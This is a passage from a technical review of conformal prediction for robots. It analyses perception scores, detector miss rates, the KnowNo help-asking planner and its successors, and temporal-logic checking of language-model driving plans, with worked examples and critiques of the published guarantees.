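The conformal guarantee behind this step applies to a threshold that engineers fix before the new image arrives, but $c^*$ comes from that image's own probabilities. If the probability on the left of the inequality is an average over images, it is the head's overall accuracy, and a head that is right 90% of the time would violate the inequality on any image that scored 0.95. If the probability is for the new image alone, the inequality is the kind of case-by-case guarantee that Barber and colleagues describe as impossible without assumptions about the data.

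An invented example shows how large the gap can be. It analyzes the published equations and uses none of Bhatt and colleagues' data. The example assumes two classes and unlimited calibration data. Nine in ten images are easy, and the head always classifies them correctly. The rest are hard, and the head is right half the time.

| Kind of image | Share of images | Class probabilities | Calibration score of the true class | $c^*$ | $u_p$ | How often the reading is right |
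|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Hard | 10% | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.10 if right, 0.90 if wrong | 0.90 | 0.95 | 50% |

For a hard image, the calibration scores below 0.90 come from all the easy images (90% of the calibration set) and the hard images that the head read correctly (5%). Every hard image therefore scores 0.95, although its reading is no better than a coin toss. The valid bound on answers that are both accepted and wrong still holds. A robot that accepts readings scoring 0.95 or above accepts every image and misreads 5% of them, which is exactly the limit.

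Making the hard images rarer raises their score. If they are one image in a hundred and the head misreads all of them, they score 0.99. A bigger calibration set doesn't help, since the example already assumes unlimited data. Recording how often the head is right at each level of raw confidence would be more informative, because it would show 50% accuracy at a raw confidence of 0.90. Bhatt and colleagues chose not to use such ordinary calibration methods because they provide no theoretical lower bound.

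The paper gives little evidence on how far real images resemble the example. In simulated driving, the average accuracy of object classification was 63.2% with the acceptance threshold at 0.5, 84.2% at 0.7 and 94.7% at 0.9. Accuracy exceeded the threshold each time, so the score may work reasonably well on average in the simulator where it was calibrated. But the three figures match 12, 16 and 18 out of 19, which suggests a very small test. An average also could not reveal a small group of hard images.

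Statisticians have studied the general problem that guarantees weaken when someone acts only on selected cases. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) warns that coverage among the selected cases may be far below the nominal level. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that recalibration can restore that coverage. When the selection depends only on the inputs, engineers compute the threshold from only the calibration examples that the same rule would have selected. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) addresses selection rules that depend on the calibration data and on the whole batch of new cases.

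In the example, suppose the engineers select images whose second-highest probability is at least 0.05, which only hard images meet. Half of these images have a calibration score of 0.10 and half have a score of 0.90, so the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.90. The prediction set for a hard image then contains both classes, which signals the uncertainty to the planner. If the engineers instead select images with $u_p \geq 0.95$, every image qualifies and recalibration has no effect. Recalibration gives coverage on average over the selected group, so it reveals the hard images only if the selection rule separates them from the easy ones.

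### From one object to a whole scene

Bhatt and colleagues define the perception score as a bound on the probability of identifying all the objects in an image, but they compute it for each object separately. Suppose a street scene contains five objects and the robot identifies each correctly with probability 0.94. In the worst case, the errors never coincide, so the five 6% chances of error add up to 30%. The probability of identifying all five correctly is then guaranteed only to be at least 0.70.

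The probability of five correct readings would be $0.94^5$, or about 0.73, if the errors were independent, and 0.94 if they always occurred together. Objects in one image share the same light, weather and camera angle, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Without knowing how the errors are related, the engineers can promise no more than 0.70 for all five. To promise 0.94, they would need about 0.988 for each.

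Dependence also affects the calibration set. The 3,000 objects came from 542 images, or about five and a half per image. A dark image with 30 objects would contribute 30 similar scores, while the next image on the road might be very different. The objects are therefore not exchangeable with an object from a new image. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using one claim from each of 3,000 images.

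Another solution is to treat each image as a single example. The engineers record the highest nonconformity score among the objects in each image and calibrate on those 542 scores. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 489th smallest. With at least 90% probability, the label sets for all the detected objects in a new image will then contain the right labels, no matter how the errors within an image depend on each other. However, the label sets will be larger. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, also prefer image-level guarantees, because such guarantees can account for interactions between objects.

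### Missed objects

A classifier can score only the objects that a detector has found. If the detector draws no box around the pedestrian in the shadow, the pedestrian gets no perception score, and the visible car and truck may both score highly. The scene then looks safe to the planner.

Detectors such as YOLO propose many boxes, each with a confidence, and discard those below a cutoff. A lower cutoff misses fewer objects but raises more false alarms. Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, chooses the cutoff so as to limit the average share of missed objects. Let $L_i(\tau)$ be the share of real objects in calibration image $i$ that have no matching box when the cutoff is $\tau$. The method takes the highest cutoff that satisfies

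$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \alpha.$$

The last term on the left assumes the worst case for the new image, that the detector misses every object in it. If the images are exchangeable, the expected share of missed objects in a new image is then at most $\alpha$. With 99 calibration images and $\alpha$ set to 20%, the average miss rate on those images has to be 19.2% or less.

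Many conformal methods for detection give guarantees that don't cover objects the detector misses. According to a review by Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, the guarantee covers these objects only if the method calibrates the cutoff on misses or enlarges the remaining boxes until they cover the missed objects. A guarantee on the class or position of detected objects does not protect the shadowed pedestrian whom the detector missed.

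Taylor and colleagues also measured how many false alarms such a guarantee produces, using a YOLOv8x detector and a separate cutoff for each weather condition. On traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, they kept misses within a 20% limit with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. For night scenes in another dataset, the same limit led to 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A planner that must wait for every reported pedestrian might never move under those conditions. Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at a cutoff near zero, so no cutoff could guarantee a lower miss rate.

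Taylor and colleagues propose letting engineers directly choose $\lambda$, the number of false alarms they will accept to avoid one miss. The system then keeps a box if its estimated probability of being a real object is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 9$, it keeps anything with at least a 10% chance of being real. This suits a planner for which a collision is far worse than an unnecessary stop. Taylor and colleagues have planned, but not yet carried out, the step that would add a conformal guarantee to the rule.

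Andéol and colleagues calibrate the cutoff first, then add margins to each box and build a set of possible labels for it. The error budgets add up, so 5% for position and 5% for labels gives 10% for both. In the first step, two of their measures only compare the number of boxes with the number of real objects, so a false box on a tree can offset a missed pedestrian.

The resulting sets can be too vague for planning, either because an object has too many possible labels or because its box covers much of the street. Taylor and colleagues found both problems when they reproduced the method with a 10% total budget. One configuration, which paired real objects with predicted boxes by position, stretched the boxes by a factor of only 1.3 but produced label sets with about 41 of the detector's 80 classes. Another, which paired them by class, averaged less than one label per set but stretched the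 boxes by a factor of nearly 18.

### Label sets for a planner

Small label sets give a planner a list of possible scenes, which a single score can't provide. For the shape with probabilities of 0.60 for pedestrian and 0.30 for post, the 90% threshold from the earlier example keeps both labels, so the planner can check each plan against both. Waiting obeys the pedestrian rule in either case, while driving on breaks it if the shape is a pedestrian. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) calls this approach conformant planning, which means finding a plan that reaches the goal from every state in a set of possible states. Conformal label sets could supply those states. But each additional object with more than one label multiplies the number of scenes. Five objects with two labels each make 32 scenes, and the only plan that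 is safe in all of them may be to stay put.

A robot can also show the prediction set to a person. Xu, Kamat and Menassa (2025), in *Seeing with Partial Certainty*, built a system that matches a user's description of a room to overhead images of the rooms in a building. If the set contains more than one room, the robot asks which one the user means. They tested it on 1,504 rooms from 43 scenes. When the robot always took the best match, it succeeded about 12% of the time. When a language model chose the plausible rooms, the robot asked for help in 15% of cases and succeeded in 19%. With conformal sets and the same amount of help, it succeeded in 31%. The low success rates show that the underlying matcher was weak. Another model wrote the room descriptions from the images, so the test does not show how well the system handles real users' vaguer requests.

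A label set is more useful when the raw confidences rank the classes well, but the ranking can be unstable. Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, sampled different versions of the same image classifier and found that they gave different label sets for the same picture. Their method ranks each class by how consistently it comes near the top across many versions. This preserves coverage and produces smaller sets when the variation is informative. A robot would need more computation for every image to run the extra versions.

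Some planners can accept only one reading of a scene. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) designs the nonconformity score to produce more single-label sets at the same coverage. A robot using it would stop less often, but the coverage guarantee does not limit the error rate among those single-label sets.

### Checking a model's description of the scene

Multimodal planners can describe a scene in sentences as well as classify objects from a fixed list. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced ConfLVLM, which splits a model's description into separate claims, scores each one and removes those that score below a conformal threshold. One version scores each claim by its CLIP similarity to the image.

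Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) found in *IntroConformal* that CLIP similarity separates true from false claims poorly. They measured the probability that a true claim scores higher than a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. CLIP reached 0.63 on descriptions of everyday photographs by LLaVA-1.5, the model family that Bhatt and colleagues used, but only 0.51 to 0.52 on descriptions by four other models. Asking the model itself whether each claim was true, and using its probability of answering "yes" as the score, gave 0.70 to 0.82 across the five models. Bhatt and colleagues' perception score also relies on CLIP, but with a trained head and a short list of road objects, which probably makes the task easier.

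With the "yes" probability as the score, 3.6% to 6.5% of the remaining claims in the average description were false, well below the guaranteed limit of 17%. This average counts a description that loses all its claims as free of error. For LLaVA-1.5, 25% of descriptions lost all their claims, and excluding those raises its error rate from 5.4% to 7.2%. With CLIP as the score, 57% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions lost every claim.

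The filter also removes many correct claims. Correct claims made up 59% of those it removed from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions and 88% of those it removed from the newer Qwen3-VL-8B's. This loses detail in a photo caption, but it can be dangerous for a robot, because removing a doubtful but correct claim that a pedestrian is at the kerb makes the street look emptier. A planner would need to treat the removed hazards as possible rather than absent. The filter also can't add a pedestrian the model never mentioned.

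Xu, Wu and colleagues directly limit the error rate among accepted claims, which is closer to what Bhatt and colleagues want from the perception score. They count the errors among the calibration claims above a threshold and compute an upper confidence limit on the true error rate. If one threshold is fixed in advance, 22 accepted claims without an error are enough to conclude with 90% confidence that the true rate is below 10%, and 45 are enough to conclude that it is below 5%. Comparing several thresholds requires a stricter limit for each.

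They tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B on claims that a named object was present in a photograph. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% among accepted claims, the system could accept only 23% of all claims. For a limit of 5%, it could accept only 14%. Letting it zoom in on doubtful cases, and recalibrating for that step, raised the share accepted at the 10% limit from 23% to 32%. This guarantee is also an average over accepted claims. In the example of easy and hard images, an error target of 1% would exclude the hard images, but with enough data a target of 6% would admit all of them. Most of the tests concerned claims that something was present, whereas the decision to keep driving depends on the opposite claim, that no pedestrian is there.

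## How can a planner's choice among actions be calibrated?

A robot that has read a scene correctly can still choose the wrong action. KnowNo, a technique by Ren and colleagues for robots that ask for help, calibrates that choice. It gives a language model a text description of the scene and uses conformal prediction to determine whether the model has one plausible next step or several.

### Turning a plan into a multiple-choice question

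The probability of a whole sentence is a product over its tokens, so longer options tend to get lower scores. KnowNo avoids this by making the model choose a single letter. Given a few examples from other scenes, the model proposes four possible next steps, which should differ in meaning. KnowNo adds a fifth option, shuffles all five and labels them A to E. It then asks the model which option is correct, takes the probability of each letter as the next token, and applies the conformal threshold to these raw confidences. If only one option passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks a person, who picks the right option from those that passed or stops the robot if none is right.

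For example, a person might say "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The instruction could mean either bowl, and microwaving the metal one could start a fire. If both options meet the threshold, the robot asks which bowl the person means.

Scoring each option by its letter instead of its whole sentence makes a large difference when the options vary in length. In one simulated task, a robot arm received vague instructions such as to move "a few blocks". When options were scored by the probability of the whole sentence, an average of 4.06 of the five remained and the robot asked for help every time. With letters, 2.17 remained and it asked 79% of the time. Correcting the sentence scores for length made no difference, so Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format itself makes the model's confidences more accurate.

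### When coverage becomes task completion

With a target of 85%, the set contains the right option in at least 85% of scenarios. To turn this into a guarantee about finished tasks, consider what can happen in each scenario:

- The set contains only the right option, and the robot carries it out.
- The set contains the right option and others, and the person picks the right one.
- The set doesn't contain the right option. If one wrong option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the person stops the robot.

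The task fails only in the last case, which happens at most 15% of the time. The guarantee does not limit how many of these failures are wrong actions rather than harmless stops.

This reasoning assumes that the person answers correctly. If the robot asks in two thirds of scenarios and 5% of the answers are wrong, the completion rate can fall by more than three percentage points.

The scene description must also be right. Suppose the object detector mistakes the metal bowl for a plastic one and misses the other bowl. The description then mentions a single plastic bowl, so the instruction looks unambiguous. The prediction set will probably contain one option, and the robot will put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking. Finally, the robot has to be able to carry out the action, since a correct decision to pick up the plastic bowl doesn't help if the gripper drops it.

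Engineers can calibrate the planner on correct scene descriptions or on descriptions from the robot's own camera and detector. If the descriptions are correct, the threshold accounts only for bad choices, and the guarantee assumes that perception makes no errors. Ren and colleagues make this assumption in their guarantee. If the descriptions come from the robot, engineers still judge the right answer by the real scene. Misreadings then give some right answers poor scores, and the threshold accounts for them, provided they are as common in use as in calibration. But a large prediction set could then come from uncertainty about the scene or about the action, which is the same problem as with a single mixed score.

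### Tasks with several steps

A robot that sorts three objects makes at least three choices, and each depends on the ones before it. The steps within a task are therefore not independent examples, just as the objects in one image are not. The remedy is also similar: Ren and colleagues treat each whole task as one calibration example and score it by its least confident correct step. If $f(x^t)_{y^t}$ is the model's raw confidence in the right option $y^t$ at step $t$, the nonconformity score of the task is

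$$S = 1 - \min_t f(x^t)_{y^t}.$$

A task whose correct options had confidences of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80 would score 0.65. The engineers compute the threshold $\hat{q}$ from these task scores in the usual way.

In use, the robot sees only the current step and can't compute the minimum over the whole task. It doesn't need to, because a minimum clears a cutoff exactly when every value does:

$$\min_t f(x^t)_{y^t} \geq 1-\hat{q} \iff f(x^t)_{y^t} \geq 1-\hat{q} \text{ at every step } t.$$

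The robot can therefore apply the same threshold at each step. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the prediction set will contain the right option at every step.

The guarantee holds even though the calibration tasks contain only situations that arise after correct actions, while a real robot may make a mistake and end up somewhere unfamiliar. As long as each set contains the right option, the robot takes the right action, alone or with help. It can leave the correct path only after a set has missed the right option, and that task already counts as a failure under the guarantee.

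Engineers could instead calibrate a separate guarantee for each step. As with several objects in one image, the error rates add up in the worst case, so a 75% guarantee for a three-step task requires about 92% at each step. A 90% guarantee for a ten-step task requires 99% at each step, and therefore at least 99 calibration examples per step. Sequence-level calibration needs at least nine tasks for the same guarantee.

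Sequence-level calibration also gives smaller sets when hard steps occur together. Suppose one task in ten takes place in a cluttered room where every step is hard. Guaranteeing 99% coverage separately at each of ten steps would require keeping the right option in about nine out of ten of those hard steps, which takes a very permissive threshold. Sequence-level calibration at 90% can miss the right option in every cluttered room, so it can use a stricter threshold everywhere. The robot then asks fewer questions overall but might fail in every cluttered room. In long tasks, the shared threshold also makes the robot keep more options even at easy steps, because the weakest of many steps sets the score.

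When several options are acceptable, such as two sodas for a person who asked for a soda, calibration uses the acceptable option in which the model has the most confidence. In a task with several steps, the person must also choose the acceptable option that the model ranks highest, because otherwise the task may follow a path that the calibration data do not represent.

### Tests on a kitchen robot and a sorting arm

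In simulation, Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials per method for each of three kinds of ambiguous instruction, with a target of 85%. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. The main alternative, Simple Set, uses no calibration and adds options in order of raw confidence until their confidences sum to the target.

They then tested two physical robots. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot fetched, stored or threw away items from a counter. Each task needed one decision, and some instructions were ambiguous or potentially unsafe. In the other test, a fixed arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a person's tastes, but the model was given only some of those tastes. The arm did this 50 times with each of the two methods that let the robot ask for help. For a fair comparison, Ren and colleagues chose Simple Set's target so that its plans would succeed as often as KnowNo's in simulation.

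| Test and method | Target | Plan succeeded | Task succeeded | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Sorting, KnowNo | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Sorting, no help | none | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0 |

KnowNo's plans met the target success rate in both tests, but in the kitchen test the rate of completed tasks fell nine points short. The kitchen robot's low-level actions succeeded only about 86% of the time, and calibrating the choice of action did not reveal this weakness. Multiplying the plan success rate of 0.87 by 0.86 gives 0.75, so failed actions account for almost the whole gap between plan success and task completion. In the sorting test, the arm failed to pick up or place an object in only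 one of KnowNo's 50 trials, which matches the gap of 0.02.

The tests largely excluded misreadings, so the gap doesn't show how much they would hurt performance. The detector in the sorting test confused dark items such as the toy peanut butter and the meat patty, so Ren and colleagues never put them in the same scene. For some of the harder kitchen tasks, they assumed the objects' locations were known. The gap would probably be larger in an ordinary kitchen.

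The robots also often asked for help. The sorting arm asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, close to the 93% expected if requests were independent across three steps. The kitchen robot acted alone in a third of trials, although its top choice would have been right in about 62%, so in roughly 29% of trials or more it must have asked for help when its top choice was right.

Some of those questions were necessary, because a top choice can be right by luck. In one kitchen scenario, a person said "put the soda in the drawer" without specifying which of the two drawers. The model favoured the top drawer, and the prediction set contained only that option, which happened to be what the person meant. Someone who meant the other drawer would have got the wrong result without being asked. The guarantee allows such failures as long as the total across all scenarios stays within the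 limit.

Ren and colleagues also repeated the kitchen planning with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E whatever the options were. Its plans still succeeded 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases, as expected from a worse model.

### Asking fewer questions

Later planners needed less help because they gave the language model easier questions. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) splits a mission into plain-language sub-tasks and links them with linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until". A formula might require a robot to deliver a drink or an apple first, and then a pen. A conventional planning program picks the next sub-task, and the language model chooses the actions. The formula here sets the order of the sub-tasks, but engineers can also use temporal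 logic to check a finished plan against safety rules.

The HERACLEs planner uses the same sequence-level calibration as KnowNo. When more than one action remains, the robot first requests another sub-task from the planning program. For example, if it is unsure which drink to fetch, it can deliver the apple instead. It asks a person for help only when no alternative sub-task exists.

On 111 simulated missions with a target of 90%, the help rate was 9% with Llama 2-13B and 20% with Llama 3-8B, compared with 81% and 67% for KnowNo. Much of the improvement seems to come from splitting up the mission. The help rate was 10% when Wang and colleagues wrote a mission of four deliveries as four sub-tasks, and 85% when they merged the deliveries into one sub-task. The comparison doesn't count the effort of writing the formula, which a person has to do beforehand.

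The multiple-choice question is much harder for a team of robots. If each robot has 28 possible actions, three robots have 21,952 joint actions. KnowNo has the model propose four options, but this becomes less reliable as the team grows. GPT-3.5's proposals included a valid joint action in 95% of planning steps for one robot, 48% for three and 20% for ten. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) have the robots choose in turn, each taking the earlier choices into account. Three robots then need 84 scores per time step. The calibration treats all the robots' choices as one sequence, so the guarantee applies to the whole team's mission.

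The S-ATLAS planner completed 94.6% of simulated missions at a target of 90% and 96.6% at a target of 95%, with one to 15 robots. With GPT-3.5, the robots asked for help with 4.4% of their decisions at the lower target and 8.1% at the higher one. With the weaker Llama 2-7B, those rates were 25% and 40%.

S-ATLAS can also let the robots choose again in a different order before they ask a person. Wang and colleagues argue that this preserves the guarantee, because the calibration sequences can vary the order too. But the robots accept an order because it leaves each of them with a single option, and selecting cases this way can weaken coverage. The success figures can't show whether the guarantee holds with reordering, because they come from tests with that feature switched off.

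HERACLEs and S-ATLAS assume that perception is free of errors. The robots are given the label and location of every object in advance, and the proofs assume that they carry out their actions without error. A robot using HERACLEs can detect through its sensors that an obstacle blocks an object or that a container is closed, but the guarantee doesn't account for mislabelled objects.

Another way to reduce the number of questions is to train the model with the prediction sets in mind. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, add a penalty to the usual training objective. Let $\delta$ be the confidence an option needs to stay in the set, $p_y$ the confidence in the right option and $p_{\text{rival}}$ the highest confidence in any wrong one. For each training example, the objective is

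$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda\, \psi(p_y, \delta)\, \max(p_{\text{rival}} - \delta,\, 0),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $\psi$ is close to 1 when the right option is well inside the set and close to 0 when it is well outside. The first term teaches the model the right answer. The penalty then pushes the strongest wrong option out of the set, but only once the right one is in it. Because $\delta$ depends on the model, the program recalculates it at intervals during training.

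The test used a small model, Gemma3-1B, which moved an agent around a simulated grid by choosing among six actions. Before training, the model needed help at every step. With a 95% target, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the help rate to 12.7%, and the added penalty reduced it to 9.7%. The share of missions completed without help rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. The benefit was proportionally larger at an 85% target, where the help rate fell from 3.7% to 1.0%, and small at 96%, where it fell from 14.4% to 13.3%.

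CoFineLLM also excludes perception errors, because the simulator gives the model a correct text description of the objects and their positions. The fine-tuned model needs a new calibration set before use, since the examples that set $\delta$ during training have already influenced the model. Wang and colleagues allow a separate set but don't require one.

### Calibrating choices made from images

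CPNav (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works directly from images to guide a robot searching an unfamiliar home for an object such as a bed or a toilet. It uses a depth camera to find moves that avoid collisions. A multimodal model, GPT-5 Nano, then scores how promising the whole view is and how promising each move is, and CPNav multiplies each move's score by the view's score.

Calibration used 500 simulated searches. Many paths can lead to the object, so for each search the program looked for the path whose lowest-scoring move had the highest score. The search's nonconformity score is one minus that move's score. With a target of 70%, the threshold was 0.940, which keeps every move that scores at least 0.06. The robot tries the highest-scoring move first. If no move scores at least 0.06, it turns back and tries another branch instead of asking a person.

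CPNav is calibrated on the images that the model receives, so its threshold accounts for misreadings that lower the scores of good moves. It doesn't account for errors in a separate query, where the same multimodal model decides whether the robot has found the object. If the model mistakes an armchair for a bed, the search ends in failure, and the proof does not allow for such a false stop. The proof also assumes that the robot moves reliably and has enough steps to explore every branch it has kept.

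Chen and colleagues compared CPNav with an uncalibrated version that always follows the highest raw score. They ran 200 searches in each of two collections of scanned buildings. CPNav raised the success rate from 81.0% to 86.0% in the first collection and from 68.5% to 77.0% in the second. These results test the guarantee only weakly, because the uncalibrated version was already well above the 70% target in the first collection. A stricter target would lower the cutoff below 0.06 and remove even fewer moves.

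On a physical robot in two apartments, CPNav succeeded in 20 of 24 searches and the uncalibrated version in 16. A difference of four searches could easily be due to chance. Both versions exceeded the 55% target. The calibration data came from simulation.

Narrowing the simulated robot's field of view affected its success rate much more than calibration did. When Chen and colleagues reduced the field of view from 131 to 69 degrees, the success rate fell from 86% to 40%. A threshold calibrated with one camera's perception errors does not protect against failures when the robot sees much less.

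None of these planners provides a separate guarantee for its perception of the scene. Bhatt and colleagues aimed to provide one with their perception score.

### Models that don't expose token probabilities

KnowNo needs the probability of each letter, but some commercial models return only text. One workaround is to ask the same question many times and use the share of answers that name each option. Ren and colleagues did this in an uncalibrated comparison method, prompting the model 20 times with different examples. It performed well at some settings but needed 20 times the computation, and in some cases the model never chose the right option, which therefore scored zero. If this happened in more calibration cases than the error rate allows, the conformal threshold would fall to zero, so the prediction set would include every option.

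Another workaround is to have the model write its confidence as a number. Chen and colleagues do this in CPNav, where GPT-5 Nano returns a list of scores between 0 and 1. The guarantee still holds with written scores, but poor scores make the threshold less selective. Chen and colleagues warn that the model's answers vary from one query to the next, which adds noise to the scores and the calibration.

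Open-weight models give engineers access to the probabilities, but getting them can still be slow. In S-ATLAS, Wang and colleagues query the model once per option, or 28 times for each robot's decision. Fine-tuning with CoFineLLM also requires access to the model's weights. Engineers have to compute their chosen score the same way during calibration and in use, and they need to calibrate again if a provider updates its model.

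## How can a plan be scored against written safety rules?

KnowNo needs a person to mark the right action in every calibration example. Bhatt and colleagues avoid this by having a program check each plan against written driving rules. They use the results to compute a decision score, $u_d$, between 0 and 1. A higher score means more certainty that a plan obeys the rules. They call this approach formal-methods-driven prediction. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a program or machine meets its requirements.

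### Writing the rules in logic

The driving rules consist of ten specifications in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". The operators here are $\Box$ (always), $\Diamond$ (eventually) and $\bigcirc$ (in the next state). Two of the ten rules are:

$$\Box(\text{red light} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{move forward})$$

$$\Box(\text{green light} \wedge \neg\,\text{pedestrian} \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\neg\,\text{wait})$$

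Under the red-light rule, the car must not move forward in any state where the light is red. Under the green-light rule, whenever the light is green and no pedestrian is present, the car must not be waiting in the next state. Basic terms such as "red light" and "wait" are called atomic propositions, and each is either true or false in a given state.

### From a written plan to pass or fail

A program can't compare an English sentence with a formula, so Bhatt and colleagues first convert the plan into a Kripke structure. This is a set of states, each labelled with the propositions that are true in it, together with the possible moves between states. The conversion has three steps:

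1. Create a first state and label it with the objects observed in the image.
2. Split the plan into phrases and create a state for each, labelled with the propositions that the phrase mentions.
3. Link the states in order and add a final state with no labels, which repeats forever.

Suppose the car faces a green light and the passenger wants to go straight. The table shows two plans that fine-tuned versions of LLaVA wrote for this situation.

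| State | "The traffic light is green. Move forward." | "Wait for the light to turn green. Move straight ahead." |
|---|---|---|
| Start | green light | green light |
| First phrase | green light | wait, green light |
| Second phrase | move forward | move forward |
| End | no labels | no labels |

A model checker called NuSMV then tests whether every path through the structure satisfies the formula. Each of these structures has only one path, and neither contains a red light, so both plans pass the red-light rule. In the plan to move forward, the light is green in the first two states and the car is not waiting in the state after either one, so the plan also passes the green-light rule. In the plan to wait, the light is green at the start but the car is waiting in the next state, so the plan fails that rule. NuSMV returns "false" along with the sequence of states that broke the rule. A plan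 complies only if it satisfies all ten rules.

### Computing the decision score

The raw confidence $c$ is the model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether its plan satisfies the rules. In their conference talk, Bhatt and colleagues show an example where the plan is to move forward at a green light and the confidence is 0.75.

The calibration set contains 400 images from the Carla simulator, each paired with a random task, such as turning left at the stop sign. For each image, the model writes a plan and gives its confidence, and NuSMV checks the plan. Each plan that passes contributes a nonconformity score of $1-c$, and plans that fail contribute nothing. Bhatt and colleagues fit a probability density, $f_{nc}$, to these scores. The decision score of a new plan with confidence $c$ is

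$$u_d = \int_0^{c} f_{nc}(x)\,dx \approx \frac{\text{number of calibration scores} < c}{\text{number of calibration scores}}.$$

This is the same calculation as for the perception score, with "yes" and "no" in place of the object classes. If "yes" is more likely, with probability $c$, then the second-highest probability is $1-c$, so the threshold $c^*$ is $1-(1-c) = c$. The method discards plans with a confidence below 0.5.

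Suppose the 19 invented calibration scores from earlier came from plans that passed. Eighteen of them are below 0.75, so the plan to move forward would have a decision score of 18/19, or about 0.95. The robot carries out a plan if its decision score reaches a chosen threshold, which was 0.7 in the main tests.

The sample prompt in the paper lists only two plain-language rules, about yielding to pedestrians and stopping at red lights. With that prompt, a model could correctly answer "yes" for a plan that breaks one of the other rules. Its confidence would then be a poorer guide to whether the plan follows all ten rules.

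### Why the checker runs only during calibration

Model checking can be slow because its running time grows linearly with the number of states and exponentially with the number of propositions in the rules. Bhatt and colleagues therefore run the checker in advance, so the robot only has to get the model's confidence and look up the score.

The saving is doubtful for plans this short. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, reports that NuSMV took less than 0.1 seconds per driving plan, while the language model that judged the plans took up to three seconds, although it also wrote an explanation. A robot could therefore check every new plan directly and get a verdict instead of an estimate. Some robot systems already do this. The Safety Chip, described in the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), checks each action the robot proposes and removes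 those that would break a temporal-logic rule.

A score computed in advance makes more sense when there are many rules, or when the rules exist only in plain language. RepV is designed for plain-language rules. A language model classifies a plan as obeying or breaking a rule, and a small trained network predicts whether a model checker would give the same result. In one test, the language model wrongly classified a driving plan as breaking the rule "always avoiding pedestrians". RepV gave a 97.1% probability that this classification was wrong, and the model checker NuSMV confirmed that the plan complied.

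### What the derivation establishes

In their talk, Bhatt and colleagues interpret a decision score of 0.7 as at least a 70% probability that the plan satisfies the specifications. The published equations don't support this, because the calibration scores come only from plans that satisfy the specifications.

Suppose engineers fix a cutoff and keep every plan whose confidence reaches it. Calibrating on passing plans lets them guarantee that

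$$P(\text{kept} \mid \text{complies}) \geq 1-\varepsilon.$$

This limits how often the robot discards a plan that complies with the rules. Safety depends on $P(\text{complies} \mid \text{kept})$, the probability that a plan the robot keeps complies, which can be low even when the robot rarely discards compliant plans.

An invented example shows how much the decision score can differ from the share of plans that comply. A model writes 100 plans and gives each a confidence of 0.9, but only 30 comply. The published formula calibrates on those 30 plans, which all have a nonconformity score of 0.1. A new plan with a confidence of 0.9 gets a decision score of 1, because every calibration score is below 0.9. The decision score would still be 1 if only one of the 100 plans complied.

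The fix is to treat pass or fail as the label to predict and to include failing plans in the calibration set. A plan that passes still scores $1-c$. For a plan that fails, the correct label is "no", so its score is $c$, which is one minus the probability of "no". The calibration set now has 30 scores of 0.1 and 70 scores of 0.9. Only the 30 passing plans score below 0.9, so the decision score is 0.30, which matches the share of plans that comply.

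The match is exact here because all the plans have the same confidence. Suppose the model also writes 900 plans with a confidence of 0.6, and none of them comply. Because 0.6 is below 0.9, the repaired score of a plan with a confidence of 0.9 rises to 930/1,000, or 0.93, even though such a plan still has only a 30% chance of complying. Like the perception score, the repaired decision score limits how often a plan is both accepted and wrong. A robot that accepts only scores of 0.93 or more will stay within that limit by carrying out a non-compliant plan in 7% of all cases, but those cases are 70 of the 100 plans it carries out.

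The same problem occurs with real data. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, searched for molecules that act against HIV in a collection where only 3% do. They computed prediction sets with 90% coverage and selected the molecules whose set contained only "active". About 80% of those selected were inactive, and more than 35% were inactive even with 99% coverage. Their method instead sets the selection threshold to limit the expected share of errors among the selected molecules. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) gives this kind of guarantee for the outputs of large pretrained models.

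A simpler estimate is the share of compliant plans among the calibration plans whose confidence is at least as high as the new plan's. That share is 30% in both versions of the example. Yang and colleagues use this kind of estimate in RepV, but with a distance instead of confidence, and their formula counts calibration cases where the prediction was wrong. The estimate is an average over a group of plans and does not account for a small calibration set, so it is not a conformal guarantee.

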